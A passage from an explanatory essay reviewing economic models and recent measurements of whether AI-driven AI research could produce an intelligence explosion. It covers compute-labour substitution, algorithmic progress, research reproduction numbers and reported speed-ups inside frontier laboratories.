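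Whether algorithms would improve explosively with a fixed stock of chips depends on the elasticity of substitution between experimental compute and research labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add this elasticity to the Jones equation to examine when such an explosion would occur.

| Elasticity | Effect of unlimited AI labour | Condition for an explosion |
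|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Makes up for any shortage of chips | λ greater than β |
| Exactly 1 | Makes up for part of it | λ times labour's weight in research greater than β |
| Below 1 | Research effort hits a ceiling | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

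One estimate of the elasticity comes from what companies did as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by using far more chips per person. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The resulting elasticity is 2.58, so on this evidence an explosion is possible if λ exceeds β.

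However, the largest models also grew enormously over this period, so a budget that once paid for many full-size tests might later be too small for one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation. They define this number as a company's research computation divided by the computation it uses to train its models. On this measure, experiments became more expensive even relative to researchers' pay, and the elasticity was estimated at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

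The same companies and years therefore support opposite forecasts, and the data behind both are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changed, and they concede that this could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The assumption also fits poorly with the estimate. If extra researchers were useless without more experiments, companies would have had no reason to hire them while the number of experiments stayed the same, yet staff numbers grew quickly. Many of the new employees may have worked on products, which the headcounts don't separate from research, or the number of experiments may have grown too.

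The estimate for raw computation is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently. That took it from above their threshold to below it, though they call the results of their checks qualitatively similar.

In practice, whether the elasticity crosses that threshold may matter less than how far below 1 it is. If chips account for half the cost of research, then by Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, unlimited labour would multiply research effort by about 325 at an elasticity of 0.89, but only by 2 at 0.5. A 325-fold limit would do little to prevent a hard takeoff.

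Which of the two estimates to use depends on whether useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest models. If a company can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. But this advantage sustains acceleration only if researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small models. Better algorithms don't help here, because they improve the experiments and the largest models in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions.

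### Algorithms that need scale

Past discoveries offer some evidence on whether small experiments are enough. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To investigate where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, undid improvements in a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error.

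Most of the improvements tested gave less than a factor of two each. All the tested improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for untested improvements brought the total to about 76, still far below 22,000.

Much of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of designs at different sizes. Language models used to rely on LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time. Transformers, which replaced them after 2017, can process a whole passage at once during training. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one, which takes a larger model.

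Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this widening gap to a typical training budget for notable AI models in 2023 and got a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide computation better between larger models and more text, which contributed another factor of 3.7. The other improvements the researchers counted contributed a factor of 2.6, and together the three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a training run about a million times smaller, the same improvements would multiply to only about 20.

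A measured rate of progress can therefore depend on the model used for comparison. Suppose a company discovers nothing new and trains the same improved kind of transformer every year, each time with more computation. Its algorithms seem to get 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens with scale. But its models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

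This is a problem for estimates of λ/β from past data, which compare growth in efficiency with growth in research. If much of the efficiency came from using old discoveries on more chips, the estimates overstate the effect of research, because they include gains that would stop when the supply of chips stopped growing. The true value for software alone could then be below 1, even if the historical estimate is well above it.

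But new algorithms could be very valuable even on a fixed stock of chips. Leading laboratories already train at enormous scale, so they could get most of the benefit at once from a design whose advantage grows with scale. Measured in doublings, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If future progress depends on similarly rare changes, smooth growth curves will predict it badly, and Byrnes's scenario of a sudden new design becomes somewhat more plausible.

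Gundlach and colleagues warn that such a design might look ordinary in small experiments, or even worse than existing ones. This supports the view that researchers need near-frontier experiments. But the team inferred the transformer's advantage in much larger models from models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If their extrapolation is right, small experiments can reveal a large advantage when researchers measure how it changes with model size.

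The extrapolation could easily be wrong, because researchers have put far less effort into learning how best to scale up LSTMs than transformers. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the training of reasoning models. By one estimate, that training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would.

### How short a round of improvement can get

Even with enough chips, each AI improvement takes time to contribute to the next. Training runs alone can take three months or more. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, matters far more than the size of each gain in determining whether growth can reach infinity.

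Suppose AI's ability starts at 1, and each three-month round adds the square of its current ability. Ability is 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after the first four rounds, and about 3.3 million after the fifth, at 15 months. Most economic models instead assume that growth is continuous. Under the same rule, continuous growth would reach infinity at the end of the first round. The version with rounds grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Only a narrow range of continuous formulas, including Ord's A · log(A), behave this way, but all faster-than-exponential growth stays finite at every date when improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length.

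Growth in rounds can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period and ability eventually passes every fixed level. The rounds fit if each is half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. If each round instead lasts six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on), the rounds still shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit.

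Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. In Ord's example, rounds follow this slower schedule and each one multiplies ability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, ability would be a number with 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over a year, yet it would never reach infinity. If the rounds shortened very slightly faster, with round n taking 6 months divided by n^1.01, ability could reach infinity in about 50 years by adding only 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

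The important question for a hard takeoff is how short a round can become. If each round makes AI 50% better and takes three months, AI becomes about five times better in a year. If each round takes two weeks, AI becomes nearly 40,000 times better. Ord expects AI labour to shorten the rounds at first, speeding up growth. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate and eventually level off.

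Chan and colleagues describe two ways around long training runs. Developers can repeatedly improve a model they have already trained, and they can make training more efficient so that a model needs less of it to reach a given ability. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. A takeoff could be dangerous even if progress never accelerated after an initial jump. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

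### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it assumes that λ stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.5, then by the equation a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times faster. They would finish a year's research in less than nine hours, even if that research included a three-month training run.

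In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers is unlikely to speed up research without limit. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would need to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI research also has steps that must wait for earlier ones. Researchers must avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

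Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. The effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together. Suppose the two start in balance. If the number of AI researchers doubles every month, but the number who can usefully work together doubles only once a year, after a year there are 4,096 times as many researchers but only twice as much effective research.

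What happens after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still explodes, though later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

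Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion. In the past, research was usually limited more by a lack of researchers than by a lack of ways to coordinate them. Automated researchers may also be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share their records instantly. But that would be a large one-time gain, and the number of researchers could outgrow it. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may try fewer different ideas than a thousand people would.

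Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises. They could test this by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They could then see at what team size additional agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

### A reproduction number for AI research

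Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these unknowns in one ratio:

reproduction number = transmitted research gain / rate at which progress gets harder

The research gain is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research. The transmitted gain is the part of this that gets through testing, approval and the training of the next system. If an improvement could make later research 10% more productive, but only 40% of that gain gets through, the transmitted gain is 4%. If the improvement also uses up easy ideas, making further progress 3% slower, the reproduction number is 4 divided by 3, or about 1.33. Each improvement then leads to more than enough further improvement to replace itself. If only 20% of the gain gets through, the number is 0.67, and the effect of each improvement fades.

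Fast progress does not prove that the reproduction number is above 1. Doubling the money and staff makes the gains arrive twice as fast, but it also uses up easy ideas twice as fast, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A company that spends heavily could therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number of 0.5, while another company with a number of 1.05 could show almost no acceleration.

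An improvement takes time to start helping, and this delay limits how fast the feedback can grow. However large the research effort, an advance can multiply by at most the reproduction number during each delay. If that number is 1.33 and the delay is six months, the advance grows by at most 78% a year.

However, Burtsev measures ability as the logarithm of how much cheaper AI makes a fixed set of research tasks. If AI makes the tasks 2 times cheaper, doubling its ability makes them 4 times cheaper, and doubling it again makes them 16 times cheaper. The limit therefore still allows growth much faster than exponential.

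The reproduction number closely resembles the multiplication factor of a nuclear chain reaction. In both cases, 1 is the threshold between growth and decay, and the generation time determines how fast either happens. But adding uranium to a pile raises its multiplication factor, because fewer neutrons escape, while adding chips in Burtsev's basic model leaves the reproduction number unchanged. Extra chips could still raise it indirectly, for example by letting more improvements through. The nuclear constants are also fixed, whereas every part of Burtsev's ratio can change as AI improves. Nobody has separately measured the research gain, the share of it that gets through, or how quickly progress gets harder.

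Burtsev's scenarios show how much depends on these missing numbers. They assume a six-month delay and, based on expert surveys, 24 years to reach human-level AI without any feedback. They also assume that progress gets much harder as AI approaches the limits of current methods, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 in every scenario. The highest values in the table below follow from Burtsev's formula.

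| Assumed research gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback far too weak to sustain itself still shortens the last stage by 19 years. An improvement takes six months to start helping, but in the fastest scenario AI goes from human level to superintelligence in less time than that, because improvements that began earlier are still arriving. Burtsev chose the research gains to illustrate different outcomes, so we can't tell from the table which one to expect.

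One company's reproduction number may also be misleading. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.3 from each of the other two through published research or shared software. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.2, so progress can sustain itself across the industry even though no laboratory could sustain it alone.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

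In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computation.

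A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable fast enough, and the slower improvement sets the long-run pace. Efficiency gains alone leave tasks that people must still do, and these delay the rest. With capability gains alone, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must be above 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

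The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Research staff has recently grown about 2.4-fold a year. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth, and the last column of the table below shows the return calculated from each one separately.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed science-test score | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
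| Computation to train language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The combined estimate is a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The lowest figure, from Gundlach and colleagues' study, would rule out a self-sustaining acceleration if taken alone. It is probably too pessimistic for a laboratory that already trains at large scale, because it ignores any gain from a future design comparable to the transformer. Tadepalli cites a version of the study in which the total gain was 6,930-fold rather than 3,360-fold, a sign of how uncertain the extrapolation is. The part of the gain that doesn't depend on scale was 2.6-fold in both versions.

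For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. If research tasks vary in length as METR's 96 test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computation, which gives a return of 3.45. The weakest assumption is that length alone makes a task hard for AI. An expert may need only an hour to decide which of two projects to pursue, yet AI might do this worse than it does a programming task that takes an expert a week.

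Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The simulations are more informative about what to measure. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs.

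The model leaves out experimental compute, so the 49% depends on the assumption that a shortage of experiments would not stop the process. This omission may also make the efficiency return too high. Dividing by staff growth alone attributes all the progress to staff, although computing budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year and paid for many more experiments. If staff and computation contributed equally, the return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8.

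The model also leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expects. This could make its forecasts too conservative. In the model, an AI with better research judgment than any human counts only as a more efficient worker on tasks people can already do.

Even a successful takeoff in AI research might not spread quickly to other fields. Ord doubts that unlimited computation would make current systems good at tasks where nobody can reliably check the answers. Results in AI research are unusually easy to check, because an AI can change a program, run it and measure the result within hours. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend more on slow and expensive physical experiments, so an AI could become far better than people at designing AI and still learn about biology only as fast as those experiments allowed.

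## Measuring the feedback from AI to AI research

Burtsev's reproduction number and Tadepalli's two returns both depend on quantities that hardly anyone has measured. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe the same feedback using quantities that AI companies could mostly get from their own records. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their rough answer is that it would not yet, but one of the alternative figures they list reverses that answer.

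### A condition with three factors

In their model, acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first is the return to research, λ/β in the earlier models, which is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises. Research effort combines human researchers, chips for experiments, and chips that run AI assistants. The second factor is how much research effort rises when the AI gets better, and the third is how much better the AI gets when its algorithms become more efficient.

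Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research much as Tadepalli does, from growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort. They measure growth in research effort by averaging the growth of all the inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each, whereas Tadepalli counts only staff. This assumes that companies spend their money well. If a laboratory spends a third of its research budget on staff, 1% more staff should add about a third of 1% to its research effort. If staff added much more than that, the laboratory would gain by hiring more people and buying fewer chips.

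### The calibration

The first factor comes out at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. This estimate comes from the relation between ECI scores and training computation, and it assumes that doubling efficiency helps as much as doubling the number of chips.

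The second factor must then be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. If a new model scores one ECI point higher than the last and raises research effort by 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds another ECI point. If research effort rises by less than 15%, each point leads to less than one further point, and the effect fades. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the feedback to sustain itself, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

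Nobody has measured this factor directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from what Anthropic's staff say. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, compounded, so the condition fails.

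On these numbers, each point leads to about 0.56 of another point, which leads to a further 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 points. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, the model implies that capability eventually grows 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. AI research could therefore speed up greatly without meeting the condition.

### How easily the answer changes

Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve but don't repeat the calibration with them. The table below applies their formula to those estimates, with research effort still tripling every year and each ECI point adding 9% to it.

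| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Further points from each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, at the largest scale | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the calibration's choice) | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 7% | 1.18 |

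With tenfold growth, the threshold falls to about 7% and the condition holds. Growth of about sevenfold a year would be enough, so the two growth estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold, give opposite answers.

But the tenfold figure does not fit well with the rest of the calibration. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. With a third factor of 6.5, the best ECI score should rise by about 17 points a year if efficiency triples annually, close to the actual 14 or 15, but by about 25 if efficiency grows tenfold. To match the actual rise with tenfold growth, the third factor would have to be about 4, and each point would then lead to only about 0.7 of another. The tenfold figure fits better if training computation has grown much more slowly since 2024, which is possible because companies have published little about it.

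Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to AI coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If faster progress came from much more effort, the return to research is lower than the value assumed in the table.

The calibration also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in, which can pay for more chips. In the fuller version of the model, the feedback loops through spending have to supply the missing 0.44. If companies increased their spending on training chips in proportion to their revenue, they would close the gap once each ECI point raised their budgets by about 7%. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, or between 7% and 8% per ECI point gained.

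This would be just enough, but better models are not the only reason revenue grew, and companies still pay for much of their research with investors' money. If they all bought more chips at once, they would also push up the price. Progress might still accelerate with the slower supply of chips, but probably not fast enough for a hard takeoff.

In a METR note, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped write the paper, describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

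### Why a fourfold speed-up is hard to interpret

The fourfold figure comes from *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), which reports a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that people are bad at estimating such gains.

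Even an accurate answer would measure only how much AI helps people with their own work, but the condition depends on how much AI raises total research effort. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people contribute a third of research effort and become four times as productive, total effort rises only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per ECI point. At 3%, the condition fails even if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year.

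The average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.3 times as productive, and the last six raised that to four times. Each of the last six then raised productivity by about 20%, which is above the threshold, although the average over all 16 is still 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, so the latest value matters more than the average.

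Researchers also disagree about how much faster AI improves when its developers work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress this way would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that far less would be enough. Its guess is that a fivefold speed-up of the researchers themselves would double the pace, and it suggests that another forecasting group's model implies about eightfold.

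The amount of code that engineers write is no better a measure. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain. The discussion of a post giving the personal views of METR's Thomas Kwa explains one limit. If half of engineers' time goes to other work that every piece of code requires, even instant coding would only double the code they produce. An eightfold increase means that AI also sped up the other work, or that engineers did less of it for each piece.

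### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow" and those that raise economic output "broad". The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic progress depends only on the narrow abilities.

Suppose algorithms keep doubling in efficiency, faster each time, but each doubling adds half as much broad capability as the one before. If the first adds four points, the second adds two, the third one, and so on. Broad capability then never rises by more than eight points in total, even though the algorithms improve without limit. Broad capability also accelerates only if the feedback in algorithms is strong enough to outweigh any such decline in what each improvement adds.

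Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term because results in AI research are unusually easy to check. It might bring rapid progress in software and mathematics but little in fields where results are harder to check. They also think it could broaden suddenly if a narrow system discovered a way for AI to learn new tasks from very few examples.

Economic output would be a late and unreliable sign of a narrow takeoff, as Yudkowsky argued for different reasons. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. We would expect this if AI's useful abilities were narrow, but also if they were broad and firms were slow to adopt them.

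Progress within AI research may come in spurts. Suppose training requires two processes that each account for half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process infinitely efficient would only halve the total. Similarly, a program that already uses half its chips' capacity can become at most twice as fast. The condition could therefore hold for a while and then fail as the easy improvements ran out.

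Anthropic tests each new model on an AI research task by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But these gains depend heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

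METR's researchers used a harder test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI agents found some improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents probably stalled because the contestants had already found the easy improvements. Leading laboratories have also spent years improving their training code, so the contest may be the better guide to what AI could add there.

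Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that AI now contributes to AI progress, but Anthropic chose moments when the person could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

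### How much research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research AI performs, which it describes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic put Claude at this level for 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of it was fully autonomous.

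The index shows how fast AI's role is growing, but not how much AI speeds up research. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI did that work instantly without affecting anything else, research would go only about 35% faster. The actual gain could be smaller if people spend a lot of time supervising AI, or larger if AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead.

The ratings may also be unreliable. Anthropic based them on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). The index could also change if people recorded different tasks.

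OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at real research tasks. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that between March and October success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In September 2026, before these figures were published, the technology writer Ramez Naam thought the results were flat. The agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in each group, and someone has to find the failures. If checking an attempt takes nearly as long as doing the task, even a doubled success rate saves little time.

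### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

All these figures measure parts of the research process, whereas METR tried to measure whether the models themselves were improving faster. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

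METR's evidence is the best so far that AI is substantially speeding up AI research. It also counts against Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of research would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. Staff using the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If METR is right that AI caused the speedup, a gain much smaller than 40-fold was enough to produce most of a doubling.

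But a 1.9-fold speed-up does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress settles at 1.9 times its old pace if each ECI point leads to about 0.47 of another. METR's range of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to feedback between 0.33 and 0.64, well below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. But if feedback were above 1, the speed-up would also pass through 1.9 as it grew. To tell these cases apart, we need to see whether the pace keeps rising when staff and chips don't grow any faster.

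The reported rise in productivity from 6-fold to 12-fold could be a sign that feedback is getting stronger. If staff and research effort really doubled their output, the change would pass the 15% threshold, provided the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But METR's figures come from informal polls and interviews and have the same problems as the fourfold estimate.

METR's measurement also depends on where the acceleration starts. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic's earlier estimate of the acceleration was 1.86-fold if it started at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it started at Opus 4.6. METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. The best score on Epoch AI's public index kept rising at about its earlier pace until September 2026. Anthropic's internal models may have pulled ahead of the models the public could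 test, or its progress may partly reflect catching up with rivals.

Outsiders cannot settle how much AI is speeding up AI research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

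METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. But bottlenecks may appear only after AI has sped up the rest of the work. Anthropic has already found that its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

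METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company's models were to its early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### What forecasters expected

In a small forecasting study in August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

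If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year. If progress became three times as fast, each year would contain three years of growth at the old pace, and effective compute would grow about 2,500-fold a year.

ECI scores rise roughly in step with the logarithm of effective compute, so METR's later result is partly comparable. If one company really reached 1.9 times its old pace by October 2026, the forecasters' 8% looks too low, because more than two years remained to reach three times the old pace. But the forecasters may have expected an early speed-up that would fade, and one company's result may not apply to the whole field. The forecasting study was also a pilot, so it is better evidence of what the forecasters believed than of how well they can predict AI.

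### The data that laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the information they would most like AI companies to share:

- how much computation each model's training has used since 2024, which would improve estimates of algorithmic efficiency;
- how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments, data and running AI assistants, and how fast each part grows;
- total research spending each year, with an index of what the inputs cost;
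- what share of technical advances AI produces, and how well it does on real training problems without help;
- randomised trials of how much more researchers achieve with a better model.

They found no public data on what laboratories spend running AI for research. Anthropic's September figures cover computation, but the 6% it reported for safety work isn't broken down into experiments and AI assistants.

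Companies could also test whether a shortage of experiments would hold back AI researchers, which existing estimates of substitution don't settle. The best test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, but this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of people would be cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both. If they expected little from doubling either one alone but a great deal from doubling both, a shortage of computation would soon hold back extra AI researchers.

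Most of this information would reveal less to competitors than the evidence Anthropic redacted. A competitor who learns that a laboratory spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI agents still doesn't know what those agents discovered.
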